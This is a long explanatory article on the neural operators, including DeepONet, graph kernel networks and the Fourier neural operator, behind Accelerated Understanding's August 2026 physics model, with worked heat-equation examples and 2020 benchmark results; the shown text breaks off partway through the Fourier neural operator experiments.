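# The neural operators behind Accelerated Understanding's physics model of August 2026

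## What was announced, and what it takes to simulate physics

Accelerated Understanding is a San Francisco start-up that builds AI models of physical processes. Its founders are Anima Anandkumar, a professor of computing and mathematical sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and Benedikt Jenik, an AI infrastructure engineer. On 25 August 2026 they unveiled a model that predicts physical phenomena in space and time and, in the company's tests, handled five trillion pieces of data in a single query, as Dastin reported in the Reuters story *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*. The model uses neural operators, a technology Anandkumar helped pioneer, instead of the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and most other language models.

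Engineers already have programs that predict heat, flow and waves, some of them very accurately. The main argument for a different kind of AI model is that these programs take a lot of computing to run.

### Fields and equations

The temperature inside a computer chip and the air pressure around a wing each have a value at every place and moment. Physicists call such a quantity a field. Mathematically, a field is a function, a rule that gives a value at every point. Here u(x, t) is the temperature at place x and time t. There are infinitely many places and moments, but a computer can store only finitely many numbers.

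The laws of physics seldom give u directly. They usually take the form of a partial differential equation (PDE), which relates how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. One of the simplest is the heat equation, here for a thin rod:

u_t = ν u_xx

The left side, u_t, is the rate at which the temperature at a given place changes. On the right, u_xx is the second derivative in space, which measures how sharply the temperature profile bends at that place. It is positive where a spot is colder than the average of its immediate surroundings and negative where it is hotter. The coefficient ν (nu) is the thermal diffusivity, a property of the material that is high for graphite and low for wood. So a spot colder than its surroundings warms up, and it warms faster when the difference is larger or the material passes heat on more readily.

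Predicting the temperature requires the equation, the starting temperature along the whole rod, and a rule for each end, known as a boundary condition. One end might stay at a fixed temperature, for example, while insulation stops heat from leaving through the other. Changing the starting temperature or either boundary condition changes the equation's solution.

### How a numerical solver works

Most PDEs of practical interest have no known formula for their solution, so engineers use a numerical solver, a program that computes an approximate solution on a grid. The first step is discretisation, which replaces the unknown function with its values at finitely many points.

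The heated rod shows the whole procedure. Barba, Cooper and Forsyth (2014), in *Spreading out*, part of an open course on numerical methods, take a graphite rod one metre long, at 0 °C throughout, then raise its left end to 100 °C and hold it there. They place 51 points along the rod, 2 centimetres apart, and advance the temperatures in small steps of time. At each step, every interior point gets a new value from its own old value and those of its two neighbours:

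new uᵢ = uᵢ + σ (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁), where σ = ν Δt / (Δx)²

Here uᵢ is the temperature at point number i, Δx is the grid spacing and Δt is the length of the time step. The bracket divided by (Δx)² approximates u_xx on the grid by comparing a point with its neighbours. If σ is ½, the new temperature is the average of the two neighbours' old ones. After one step, the point beside the hot end goes from 0 to 50 °C. After two steps, the next point is at 25 °C. After three, the first three interior points are at 62.5, 25 and 12.5 °C, so heat is spreading down the rod as it should.

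A longer time step would reach the answer sooner, but there is a limit. Doubling the step, so that σ is 1, sends the point beside the hot end to 100 °C, then back to 0, then to 200 °C, while its neighbour drops to −100 °C. No part of a real rod could become hotter than its hot end. Barba and colleagues explain that errors in this scheme grow whenever σ exceeds ½. Because σ contains the square of the spacing, a finer grid requires a much shorter step. For the graphite rod, whose diffusivity is 0.00122 square metres per second, the longest stable step is about 0.16 seconds at 2-centimetre spacing and 0.04 seconds at 1 centimetre. Implicit schemes, which solve for all the new temperatures together, can take longer steps, but each step takes more computation.

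### Why simulation is expensive

Simulating one minute of the rod takes about 19,000 point updates on the 2-centimetre grid and almost 150 million at a spacing of 1 millimetre. A laptop can still do this easily, because the rod has only one dimension.

Real objects have three dimensions. Halving the spacing in each direction gives eight times as many points, and halving the time step doubles the number of moments, so the total goes up by a factor of 16. (In the simple scheme above, the time step must shrink fourfold, so the factor is 32.) Four successive halvings, enough to go from 1 millimetre to about 0.06, multiply the number of points in space and time by more than 65,000. In an interview for Latent Space's *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*, Anandkumar said that industrial scale starts at "a few hundred grid points" per dimension, and put the resulting total at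 hundreds of billions of values, or even a trillion. That total fits the upper end of "a few hundred". Seven hundred points along each direction in space and along time make 240 billion, and three hundred make about 8 billion, before counting the several quantities, such as pressure and velocity, that a solver may have to track at each point.

Coarser grids need less computing, but they can miss important details. Anandkumar (2026) writes in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* that today's global climate models cannot resolve clouds, the largest source of uncertainty in their predictions, and that doing so with current methods would take several orders of magnitude more computing than exists. Her more extreme example is Schrödinger's equation, which governs the behaviour of electrons. An exact numerical solution for a molecule with about a hundred electrons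 would take longer than the age of the universe. The unknown function depends on the positions of all the electrons, so each electron adds three dimensions to the grid. Scientists use approximations instead, and choosing a suitable one can take deep expertise.

A solver's result also holds for only one starting state, one material and one shape, so an engineer who changes any of them has to run the solver again. Designing an aerofoil can require thousands of runs, as Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020) note in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*. For a complete aircraft, simulation takes tens of millions of core hours, according to Aviation Week's *Physics-Based AI Promises To Accelerate Aerospace Design Optimization*. Ten million core hours would keep a single processor core busy for over 1,100 years, or ten thousand cores for six weeks. Chip makers face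 a similar search for layouts that control heat as they pack more transistors into less space. Accelerated Understanding is already working with manufacturers on this problem, Anandkumar said in Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026).

### Learning a substitute for the solver

One option is to replace the solver with a surrogate, a fast, approximate model fitted to examples of the solver's results. Today the surrogate is often a neural network.

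A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the 51 starting temperatures on the rod. The first layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, repeating this with different weights to produce a new list. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the new list. A common choice replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each later layer does the same to the list it receives, and the last layer gives the output, which could be the 51 temperatures one minute later. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers could compute only what a single round of weighted sums can.

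The weights start out more or less random, and so does the output. Training is the process that adjusts them. Engineers first run a solver on many different inputs to collect example pairs, each with an input a and a solution u. They then look for the weights that make the average error over the N pairs as small as possible. Kovachki, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Operator*, write this as

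minimise (1/N) Σ ‖u⁽ⁱ⁾ − G(a⁽ⁱ⁾)‖²

where G is the network, the sum runs over the examples, and the double bars measure the size of the gap between the true solution and the predicted one. A procedure called gradient descent works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this a great many times. The engineers then check the network on pairs they kept out of training.

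Once trained, a network can go from the rod's first state to its last in one pass, whereas a solver needs 366 steps to simulate one minute on the coarse grid because longer steps would be unstable. The network is also differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in the input would change the output. *Neural Operators for Accelerating Scientific Simulations and Design* (Azizzadenesheli, Kovachki and colleagues, 2023) points out that conventional solvers generally lack this property, which makes searching for a good design slow. With a differentiable network, a chip designer can learn both how hot a spot is and which way to move a component to cool it.

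However, a slow solver makes the training examples slow to produce, and a surrogate that needs a thousand solver runs for training saves no time if the engineer has only two hundred questions. The surrogate's accuracy is also limited by its examples. Anandkumar writes that standard data-driven AI struggles beyond the range of its training data and is typically overconfident there. An engineer exploring unusual designs is likely to go beyond that range.

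### The trouble with a fixed grid

Ordinary networks have another problem. The 51 temperatures in the list at the start are samples of a function, but the network's weights are tied to positions in that list.

On the rod's 51-point grid, a layer that links every input to every output has 51 × 51 = 2,601 weights. Refining the grid to 101 points raises that to 10,201, but training has provided values for only the original 2,601. The number of weights grows even faster in two dimensions. Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems* gives the example of a temperature map of California, which has 16,384 values on a 128 × 128 grid and 65,536 on a 256 × 256 grid. A fully connected layer that turns one such map into another would need about 268 million weights for the coarser grid and 4.3 billion for the finer one, although both grids represent the same temperatures.

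Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, avoid this difficulty. They slide one small set of weights across the grid, so they can run on a grid of any size. But the set spans a fixed number of points, and therefore a different distance on each grid. Five neighbouring points cover 8 centimetres of the 51-point rod, 4 centimetres of the 101-point rod and 1 centimetre of a 401-point rod. Berner, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning*, show that as the grid gets finer, the stretch a layer can take into account shrinks towards a single point. The solver's update rule also combines a few neighbouring points, but its σ contains the spacing and so adjusts when the grid changes, whereas the weights a convolutional network has learned on one grid do not.

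Berner and colleagues observed this effect when they trained networks on 128 × 128 grids to predict the swirl of a fluid from the force stirring it. A U-Net, a widely used convolutional design, did well at that resolution and poorly at others, and a Transformer built for images had much the same problem. Training the U-Net on a mixture of 64, 128 and 256 points per side helped at those three resolutions, but its accuracy still fell on finer grids.

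One remedy is to leave the network on its own grid and fill in the values between its points by interpolation. This may be good enough for a smooth temperature profile, but Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that it does badly on turbulent flow. The coarse prediction lacks the small eddies, and interpolation cannot restore them.

If every simulation uses the same grid, a specialised network can be more accurate than one designed to work on any grid, as Berner and colleagues acknowledge. But engineering simulations rarely all use the same grid. Many solvers place extra points where the solution changes quickly, so each run has its own grid. Fine simulations also take a lot of computing time, so a typical collection contains a few of them and a larger number of coarse ones. A network with a fixed grid cannot learn directly from both.

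### What a simulator is asked to do

When the chip designer moves a block of transistors, the input is a map of where the chip gives off heat and how well each part conducts it. This map is a function of position. The output is another function, the temperature at every place and time. For the rod, the input is the starting temperature along its length. For a weather forecast, the input is the current wind and temperature around the globe, and the output is the same quantities at a later time. For a catheter designer, the input is the shape of the tube's inner wall, and the output is the flow through the tube.

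In each case, the goal is to find the whole solution for a given starting state, material or shape. Engineers use a grid only because computers need one, so two engineers who choose different grids for the same chip are still solving the same problem.

A solver computes the solution for one input at a time. Someone comparing a thousand layouts would rather have a mapping from any input function to its solution function, which mathematicians call an operator. Li and colleagues describe approximating the operator as typically much harder than solving the equation once, since the approximation has to hold for inputs that no solver has been run on.

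## 1995 to 2020: learning a mapping between functions

Operator learning means approximating an operator from example pairs of input and output functions. The mathematics behind it is about 25 years older than the first practical methods. Chen and Chen proved in *Universal approximation to nonlinear operators by neural networks with arbitrary activation functions* (1995) that a neural network can approximate any continuous operator as closely as desired. An operator is continuous if a small enough change in the input function changes the output function only slightly. For example, heat flow along a rod is continuous because making the rod slightly warmer at the start makes it only slightly warmer later.

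Mathematicians already had theorems of this kind for networks that turn one list of numbers into another. Chen and Chen wanted to approximate the whole output of a changing system, not only its value at one fixed point.

Their theorem requires the input functions to come from a compact set, which roughly means that finitely many of them can stand in for all the others to within any chosen tolerance. The starting temperatures of a rod form such a set if there is a fixed limit on how high they go and how steeply they change. But researchers often draw their training inputs from a random process with neither limit. *Error estimates for DeepOnets* (2021) points out that the condition excludes most examples of practical interest, and that the theorem gives no information about how large the network has to be. The paper also proves a version without the compactness condition.

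### DeepONet

Lu, Jin and Karniadakis turned the theorem into a practical method in 2019. Their deep operator network, or DeepONet, keeps the two-part structure of Chen and Chen's network and gives each part more layers.

One part, the branch network, takes in the input function's values at a fixed set of points. For the rod, these could be the 51 starting temperatures. It puts out a list of p numbers, b₁ to b_p. The other part, the trunk network, takes in a place and a time and puts out p numbers of its own, φ₁ to φ_p. The predicted temperature is the sum of their products:

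u(x, t) ≈ b₁ φ₁(x, t) + b₂ φ₂(x, t) + … + b_p φ_p(x, t)

Each φ is a shape in space and time that is the same for all starting temperatures. The branch network computes how much of each shape to add. Since the trunk network accepts any place and time, the output is a function, and an engineer can get the temperature between grid points.

The input side is less flexible, because a branch network built for 51 temperatures cannot take in 101. Kovachki and colleagues found that the error of a standard DeepONet grew as they described the input function with more points. One of several remedies is to always sample the input at the same points, whatever grid the data came on.

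Another limitation comes from the fixed shapes. *A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning* (2023) suggests that DeepONet may owe its performance to a link with low-rank approximation, which summarises an operator with a small number of shapes. This works well for heat flow, which quickly smooths out fine detail, but much less well for a sharp front travelling down a pipe, because a sum of a few fixed shapes cannot reproduce a steep edge at every position the front passes through. Kovachki and colleagues note that p has to be very large for equations dominated by this sort of transport.

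### Green's functions

Neural operators began from an older piece of mathematics, which George Green developed in the nineteenth century to solve linear PDEs.

Take a rod of length 1 with both ends held at zero degrees, and a heater along it that gives off heat f(y) at each place y. After a while the temperature stops changing. In suitable units, the heat equation with a source then reduces to

−u″ = f, with u(0) = u(1) = 0

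where u″ is another way to write u_xx. Suppose that all the heat comes from a single point y, with total strength 1. Everywhere else u″ is zero, so the temperature follows straight lines, rising from zero at one end to a peak at y and falling back to zero at the other end. This tent-shaped profile is the Green's function of the problem:

G(x, y) = x(1 − y) if x ≤ y, and y(1 − x) if x ≥ y

It gives the temperature at x due to a unit of heat at y. Because the equation is linear, the temperatures due to two heaters simply add up. Any heater is in effect a row of tiny ones, so the full solution is an integral:

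u(x) = ∫ G(x, y) f(y) dy

The equation relates the temperature at a point only to its immediate surroundings, but its solution at that point depends on the heat everywhere along the rod.

Let the heater's output be f(y) = y², so that it is strongest at the right-hand end. The exact solution is u(x) = (x − x⁴)/12, which is 0.03646 in the middle of the rod. A computer would replace the integral with a sum over grid points. With a spacing of 1/4, the points between the ends are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. There G(0.5, y) is 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125, and f is 0.0625, 0.25 and 0.5625. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 0.1406. Multiplying by the spacing, since each point represents a quarter of the rod, gives 0.03516. Finer grids get closer to the exact value:

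| Spacing | Sum of G × f | Sum × spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.1406 | 0.03516 |
| 1/8 | 0.2891 | 0.03613 |
| 1/16 | 0.5820 | 0.03638 |
| Exact integral | | 0.03646 |

The formula for G is the same in every row. It gives three weights for the midpoint on the coarsest grid and seven on the next grid.

### Discretisation invariance

Kovachki and colleagues call a model with a fixed number of weights discretisation-invariant if it meets three requirements. It must accept the input function at any set of points, it must give the output at any point, and its predictions must converge to those of a single operator as the grid gets finer.

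The middle column of the table shows why the last requirement is necessary. A sum that leaves out the spacing also accepts any grid, but its result roughly doubles each time the number of points doubles. Kovachki and colleagues note that many networks designed for graphs also run at any resolution without converging.

"Invariance" is a slightly misleading name, since 0.03516 and 0.03613 are different answers. Berner and colleagues use the term "discretization convergent" instead. The difference between the answers on two grids is an error that engineers can make as small as they like by refining both grids.

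Convergence is also no guarantee of a correct answer. Suppose that a model had learned a version of G that was 2 percent too large everywhere. On finer and finer grids its prediction for the middle of the rod would converge to 0.03719, and no amount of refinement would bring it to 0.03646. For a model M that approximates a true operator S, Kovachki and colleagues split the error in two:

total error ≤ ‖M_L(a) − M(a)‖ + ‖M(a) − S(a)‖

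Here M_L is the model run on a grid of L points. The first term is the discretisation error, which shrinks as L grows. The second is the approximation error, which depends on the weights and training. A conventional solver's error keeps falling as the grid gets finer, whereas a neural operator's error levels off.

Kovachki and colleagues proved that neural operators built from kernel integrals are discretisation-invariant, provided that the functions involved are continuous. The proof replaces each integral with a sum, as in the table. It applies in the limit of ever finer grids, so errors on coarse grids can still be large. These include aliasing, in which a wave too short for the grid to resolve appears as a longer one.

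### From one kernel to a deep network

The Green's function of the heated rod has a simple formula, but most Green's functions do not. *Neural Operator: Graph Kernel Network for Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) proposed learning the function instead. The paper replaced G(x, y) with κ(x, y), a small neural network that takes two places and outputs a number. A function used this way in an integral is called a kernel.

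They tried the idea on the rod equation, training on 2,048 random heat sources, and the learned kernel closely matched the true Green's function. On a two-dimensional version of the problem, the kernel method had a smaller error with about five training examples than an ordinary fully connected network had with 100.

A model that has learned the right kernel can also handle inputs unlike those it was trained on. Kovachki and colleagues trained on continuous heat sources, and explain that an accurate kernel would give accurate solutions even for sources that jump from one value to another. Surrogates usually perform poorly outside their training range, and this exception depends on the equation being linear in the source.

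Most useful operators are nonlinear. For example, when water seeps through rock, one operator maps the permeability a(x), or how easily water passes at each place, to the pressure u. If a pump adds water at a fixed rate, doubling the permeability everywhere halves the pressure. But a kernel integral with a as its input doubles its output when a doubles, so no single kernel, however well trained, can represent this operator.

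The remedy is the same as in ordinary networks: stack several layers and put a nonlinear function between them. One layer of a neural operator computes

v_next(x) = σ( W v(x) + ∫ κ(x, y) v(y) dy )

where v is the function that enters the layer. The integral collects information from the whole region. The term W v(x) carries forward what the layer below computed at x itself, using the same weights W at every place. Kovachki and colleagues took this term from residual networks, a common design for very deep networks. Finally, σ is a simple nonlinear function like those in ordinary networks. Many versions also add a constant inside the brackets.

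Before the first layer, a small network turns the input at each point, such as the position and the permeability there, into a longer list of numbers. This step is called lifting. In the graph kernel network the list has 64 entries, so v consists of 64 functions and κ(x, y) is a 64 × 64 table of weights. The model can use the extra functions to hold intermediate results. After the last layer, another small network, called the projection, turns the 64 numbers at each point into one pressure. Both networks work on each point separately, so neither depends on the grid.

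Li, Kovachki and colleagues applied the same layer six times and made the kernel depend on the positions x and y and the permeability at each. Otherwise the permeability would enter only at the start, and its influence would fade with each layer. Their kernel network has about 4.7 million weights on any grid, compared with 268 million in a single fully connected layer for a 128 × 128 map.

### Neural operators are neural networks

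According to Dastin, Accelerated Understanding describes its system as a different type of AI model. It does differ from a Transformer, but a neural operator is still a deep neural network, not an alternative to one as people sometimes assume. It has layers, weights and nonlinear functions, and engineers train it by gradient descent on example pairs. The kernel, the lifting step and the projection are usually small neural networks themselves.

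An ordinary layer acts on a list of numbers, whereas a neural operator's layer turns one function into another, and its weights define a rule that applies at every location. Kovachki and colleagues show that this difference disappears on a single fixed grid. With the three interior points of the coarse rod, for example, the kernel integral is a 3 × 3 table of weights, like any fully connected layer. Attention, the central operation of a Transformer, is also a particular kind of kernel integral.

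### How large must the network be?

*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) presents two main results in the approximation theory of neural operators. One is discretisation invariance and the other is universal approximation, which extends Chen and Chen's theorem to the new design. In the version by Kovachki and colleagues, for any continuous operator S, any compact set of input functions and any tolerance ε, there is a neural operator M with

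‖S(a) − M(a)‖ ≤ ε for every input a in the set

The theorem covers a wider range of functions than the 1995 result, including some with jumps, such as the permeability of layered rock. A related theorem bounds the average error over random inputs and does not require compactness.

The proof builds the network in three stages. Kernel integrals first reduce the input function to a finite list of numbers. An ordinary network then turns this list into a second one, which the last layer uses to combine fixed functions into the output function. This is close to a DeepONet, so the proof does not explain why deeper neural operators do better in practice. The proof also sets the W terms to zero and leaves out lifting and projection, although Kovachki and colleagues found that all of these help.

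More importantly, the theorem only guarantees that a good network exists. That network might need more weights than any computer can hold. Even if it is small, engineers might need too many solver runs to train it, or gradient descent might settle on worse weights. Kovachki and colleagues leave all three questions open.

On the number of weights, later work gave a discouraging answer for operators in general. Lanthaler and Stuart (2023), in *The Parametric Complexity of Operator Learning*, start from a known problem with ordinary networks. Among functions of D variables that are r times differentiable, there are some that a network can approximate to within ε only if it has at least ε^(−γD/r) weights, where γ is a positive constant. With many variables, a small gain in accuracy can require an enormous increase in size. An input function has, in effect, infinitely many variables, so operators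 can be worse still. Lanthaler and Stuart proved that some operators need at least

exp( c ε^(−1/((α + 1 + δ) r)) )

weights once ε is small enough. Here r is the number of times the operator is differentiable, and α measures how quickly the finer waves in the input functions die away, so it is larger for smoother inputs. The number δ can be as small as one likes, and c is a positive constant. Smoother operators and smoother inputs make the bound less severe, but it remains exponential.

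With α = 2 and r = 1, and ignoring δ, a bound of one million weights at some level of error rises to more than eight trillion at a tenth of that error. If the number of weights grew only with the square of 1/ε, it would go from one million to 100 million.

The bound applies to DeepONet, and Lanthaler and Stuart proved a variant for the Fourier neural operator. Some networks with unusual nonlinear functions avoid the bound in theory, but they might need an impractical number of digits to store each weight.

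However, the theorem is about the hardest operators of a given smoothness, and operators that come from physics have more structure. Sometimes a good numerical method already exists. The update rule for the heated rod is a weighted sum of neighbouring temperatures, which a network layer can reproduce exactly. If a solver reaches the required accuracy in a moderate number of such steps, a network of moderate size can do the same. In other cases, the solution depends so smoothly on the input that a few terms of a power series are enough to describe it. For Burgers' equation with viscosity, a simple model of fluid flow, a change of variables leads to an explicit solution, which researchers have used to prove much better bounds for DeepONet.

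Lanthaler and Stuart added an example of their own, the Hamilton–Jacobi equations, which appear in mechanics and optimal control. These equations have characteristics, curves along which the PDE reduces to ordinary differential equations in time. They designed a network that learns how points move along these curves and then reconstructs the solution from where the points end up. They proved that the network's size grows only as a power of 1/ε, at least over times short enough for the solution to stay smooth.

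No one has a general test for which operators a network of reasonable size can approximate. Lanthaler and Stuart consider such a test out of reach at present, and point out that mathematicians lack one even for standard numerical solvers. So engineers have to train a neural operator and compare its results with a solver's to find out whether it is accurate enough for a chip or an aircraft wing.

### The graph kernel network in practice

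Li, Kovachki and colleagues did this for water seeping through a square of rock. The rock was made of random patches, each with a permeability of 12 or 3, and a conventional solver computed the correct pressures.

To compute the integrals, they treated the grid points as nodes in a graph (a set of points joined by links) and linked each point to all others within a fixed distance. Each layer averages the contributions from each point's neighbours, weighted by the kernel. Averaging serves the same purpose as multiplying by the spacing did for the rod. Because the distance is a physical length, each point has more neighbours on a finer grid, whereas the number of neighbours in a convolutional network is fixed.

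After training on 100 examples on a 16 × 16 grid, the network had an error of 5.3 percent on that grid and 5.9 percent on a 61 × 61 grid not used in training. Moving to a coarser grid increased the error more, from 5.4 percent on a 31 × 31 training grid to 7.9 percent on the 16 × 16 grid. The researchers attribute this to the coarser grid losing part of the kernel.

They then compared several methods with 1,024 training examples, training each one afresh at every resolution:

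| Method | 85 × 85 | 141 × 141 | 211 × 211 | 421 × 421 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 2.5% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Graph kernel network | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Compression plus neural network | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Reduced basis method | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The convolutional network's error more than quadrupled, even though it was trained and tested on the same grid. The graph kernel network's error hardly changed, but the reduced basis method, a classical technique that builds solutions from a few typical patterns, was more accurate at every resolution. That method requires knowing the equation, which the graph kernel network does not. The compression method, which finds typical patterns in the data and links them with an ordinary network, also had lower errors than the graph kernel network. Neither the reduced basis method nor the compression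 method can give a solution on a grid other than the one it trained on.

The graph kernel network's main drawback was the amount of computation it needed, because the number of links grows with the square of the number of points. A 421 × 421 grid has 177,241 points and therefore about 31 billion pairs, even though the problem is two-dimensional and has no time dimension. Linking only nearby points reduces computation but loses accuracy. In a test with 200 sample points, extending the links from 0.15 of the square's width to its full width reduced the error from 7.0 to 4.8 percent but increased the number of links from 2,770 to 38,690.

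For large grids, the researchers trained on small random samples of the points, usually a few hundred at a time. This made the computation manageable, but they acknowledged that sampling discards information and put their network at a disadvantage against the compression and reduced basis methods. Kovachki and colleagues describe several more efficient ways to compute the integral. One splits the kernel by distance and uses coarser grids for points that are far apart, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of points. Another is the Fourier layer, which the group introduced later in 2020 and which does not compare points in pairs.

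## 2020 to 2021: the Fourier neural operator

In October 2020, Li and colleagues introduced the Fourier neural operator (FNO), which computes the kernel integral with waves instead of pairs of points. In their practical guide, *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025) describe it as the most widely adopted neural operator.

### From pairs of points to waves

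A direct kernel integral compares every pair of points, so graph-based designs still sample the points to reduce computation, as *FTD-GNO* (2026) describes. Li and colleagues instead kept all the points and simplified the kernel. They removed its dependence on the input function and assumed κ(x, y) = κ(x − y), so one place's influence on another depends only on the displacement between them. This is exactly right for heat spreading around a ring of uniform material, but wrong for the rod with cold ends. There the Green's function gives 0.25 at a unit heater in the middle of the rod, but only 0.09 at a heater a tenth of the way along, because the nearby cold end draws off more of the heat. The rest of the network has to make up for this restriction.

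An integral of this form is a convolution, and convolutions have a very simple effect on waves. Take the wave e^(2πiky), which completes k cycles around a ring of length 1. (The exponential is a compact way to write a cosine and a sine together.) Substituting z = x − y gives

∫ κ(x − y) e^(2πiky) dy = e^(2πikx) ∫ κ(z) e^(−2πikz) dz

The integral on the right does not contain x, so it is a single number for each k. Convolving a wave with κ can therefore change only its height and its position along the ring. Any reasonable function on the ring is a sum of these waves, called Fourier modes, so convolving it with κ takes one multiplication per mode.

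The remaining work is splitting the function into modes and adding them up again. The obvious method is no faster than before, because each of n modes requires a sum over n points. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) gets the same result with far fewer operations. It separates the even-numbered points from the odd-numbered ones, computes a transform of half the length for each group, and combines the two with about n further operations. Each half-length transform is split in the same way, and so on for log₂ n rounds, so the total grows as n log n. For the 421 × 421 grid from the rock problem, n log₂ n is about 3.1 million, roughly one ten-thousandth of the number of pairs of points.

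### One Fourier layer, step by step

A Fourier layer takes in v, which in the two-dimensional experiments of 2020 consisted of 32 functions on the same grid. This number is the layer's width. The layer does the following:

1. Apply the FFT to each of the 32 functions. The result is one complex number for each function and mode, which records the wave's height and shift.
2. Keep only the lowest modes, for example the first 12 in each direction, and set the rest to zero.
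3. Multiply each remaining mode by a learned matrix R(k). Mode k has 32 numbers, one from each function, and R(k) is a 32 × 32 table of weights that mixes them. Every mode has its own matrix.
4. Apply the inverse FFT, which adds the waves up into 32 functions on the grid.
5. Add W v(x), the pointwise linear path found in other neural operators. This path bypasses the transform, so it carries fine detail that step 2 removed.
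6. Apply the nonlinear function σ at every point.

In one line, with F for the Fourier transform:

v_next(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹(R · F v)(x) )

Li and colleagues placed four of these layers between the usual lifting and projection networks. They also tried making R depend on the modes of the input function, as the earlier graph kernel depended on the permeability. A linear dependence performed about as well as fixed matrices, and a small neural network did worse, so they kept the fixed matrices.

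The two transforms take on the order of n log n operations for each function. The matrices in step 3 act on only a few modes regardless of the number of grid points, and the work in steps 5 and 6 is proportional to n. For a given network, the total work therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

The matrices hold most of the weights. Their number in each layer is about

width² × (modes per dimension)^(number of dimensions)

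Each entry is a complex number, which takes two real numbers to store, but for real-valued data half of the modes duplicate the other half, so storage averages one real number per entry. With a width of 32 and 12 modes per dimension, a two-dimensional layer has 32² × 12² = 147,456 weights. A three-dimensional layer has 12 times as many, about 1.8 million, and a fourth dimension would multiply this by 12 again.

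Each matrix belongs to a wave, and a wave with three cycles across the region is the same wave on 64 points as on 1,024. The formula therefore does not contain n, and a finer grid needs no extra weights, whereas a fully connected layer would need many more.

### A worked example: heat on a ring

For the heat equation, it is possible to work out the right matrices by hand. Take a ring of length 1 with ν = 0.01 and the starting temperature

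u(x, 0) = sin(2πx) + 0.5 sin(6πx)

This is a wave with one cycle plus a wave with three cycles and half the height. The second derivative of sin(2πkx) is −(2πk)² sin(2πkx), so the heat equation leaves the shape of each wave alone and shrinks its height at a rate of ν(2πk)². After a time t, the height has fallen by a factor of

exp( −ν (2πk)² t )

At t = 1 this is 0.674 for the first wave and 0.0286 for the second, which started at 0.5 and ends at about 0.014:

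u(x, 1) = 0.674 sin(2πx) + 0.014 sin(6πx)

A single Fourier layer of width one can represent this solution exactly, with R(1) = 0.674, R(3) = 0.0286, W = 0 and no nonlinear function. With the right value of R for every other mode, the layer gives the solution for any starting temperature made up of the modes it keeps.

Engineers have long solved equations this way, using spectral methods. As *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) explains, a spectral method takes its multipliers from the PDE, whereas an FNO learns them from data. An FNO can learn the multiplier for a wave only from examples that contain that wave. If every training example contained only waves with one or three cycles, R(2) would keep its initial value.

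The example also shows when a layer can safely discard the higher modes. By t = 1, a wave with 13 cycles has shrunk by a factor of about 10²⁹, so a layer that keeps 12 modes can omit it with no meaningful loss of accuracy. At t = 0.01, the same wave still has about half its height, so omitting it would make the answer visibly wrong if the starting temperature contained much of it.

### Why turbulence needs several layers

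In the heat equation, each wave evolves on its own. In a moving fluid, waves interact. Burgers' equation contains the square of the velocity, and squaring a wave creates a new one:

sin²(2πx) = ½ − ½ cos(4πx)

A wave with one cycle has produced a wave with two. Similarly, multiplying a wave with one cycle by one with three produces waves with two and four. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues describe how, in Burgers' equation, this process passes motion from medium-sized waves to ever finer ones, until viscosity damps them out. The Navier–Stokes equations, which govern real fluids, behave in a similar but more complicated way.

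A linear Fourier layer can only rescale and shift the waves it receives, so even a stack of these layers cannot turn a wave with one cycle into a wave with two. The nonlinear function in step 6 creates new waves. The next layer can rescale these, and its nonlinear function can combine them further.

Conventional solvers for turbulence often alternate between frequency space and the grid, as an FNO does. A pseudo-spectral solver computes derivatives by multiplying in frequency space, returns to the grid to multiply velocities, and repeats this for thousands of short time steps. An FNO replaces these prescribed steps with a few learned layers.

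The network's output can contain high modes even though it discards them inside each layer. When Li and colleagues kept only the lowest 20 modes of the true solution to one fluid problem, the error was about 2 percent. Their network kept only 12 modes in each layer, and its error on the same problem was at most 1 percent.

The nonlinear functions also help make up for the simplified kernel. A 2021 theorem, restated by Duruisseaux and colleagues, shows that FNOs can approximate any continuous operator between suitable spaces of periodic functions as closely as desired, for inputs from a compact set. As with the earlier theorems of this kind, the network may have to be impractically large. For several PDEs with smooth structure, however, proofs show that the required size grows only moderately as the permitted error shrinks.

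### The experiments of 2020

Li and colleagues tested the FNO on three problems. The results explain why researchers took up the design, but they are now historical and give little indication of how accurate current models are. Except where noted, the group trained on 1,000 examples, tested on 200 others and used a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. The errors below are relative to the size of the true solution.

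The first problem was Burgers' equation on a ring, with the starting velocity as the input and the velocity at time 1 as the output. The group generated the examples with a solver on 8,192 points, then removed points to make coarser versions. The FNO's error stayed between 1.4 and 1.6 percent from 256 to 8,192 points, while a convolutional network's error rose from about 10 to 32 percent. The graph kernel network had errors of 6 to 7 percent, and a low-rank network similar to DeepONet came closest to the FNO, at about 2 percent.

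The second was Darcy flow, the flow of water through patchy rock, on the same four grids as in the graph kernel experiments. The FNO's error was 1.1 percent on the three coarser grids and 1.0 percent on the finest. In the paper's table, the reduced basis method, the best of the others, had 2.3 to 2.6 times the FNO's error, although the paper's text describes the FNO's error as nearly an order of magnitude lower than any competitor's.

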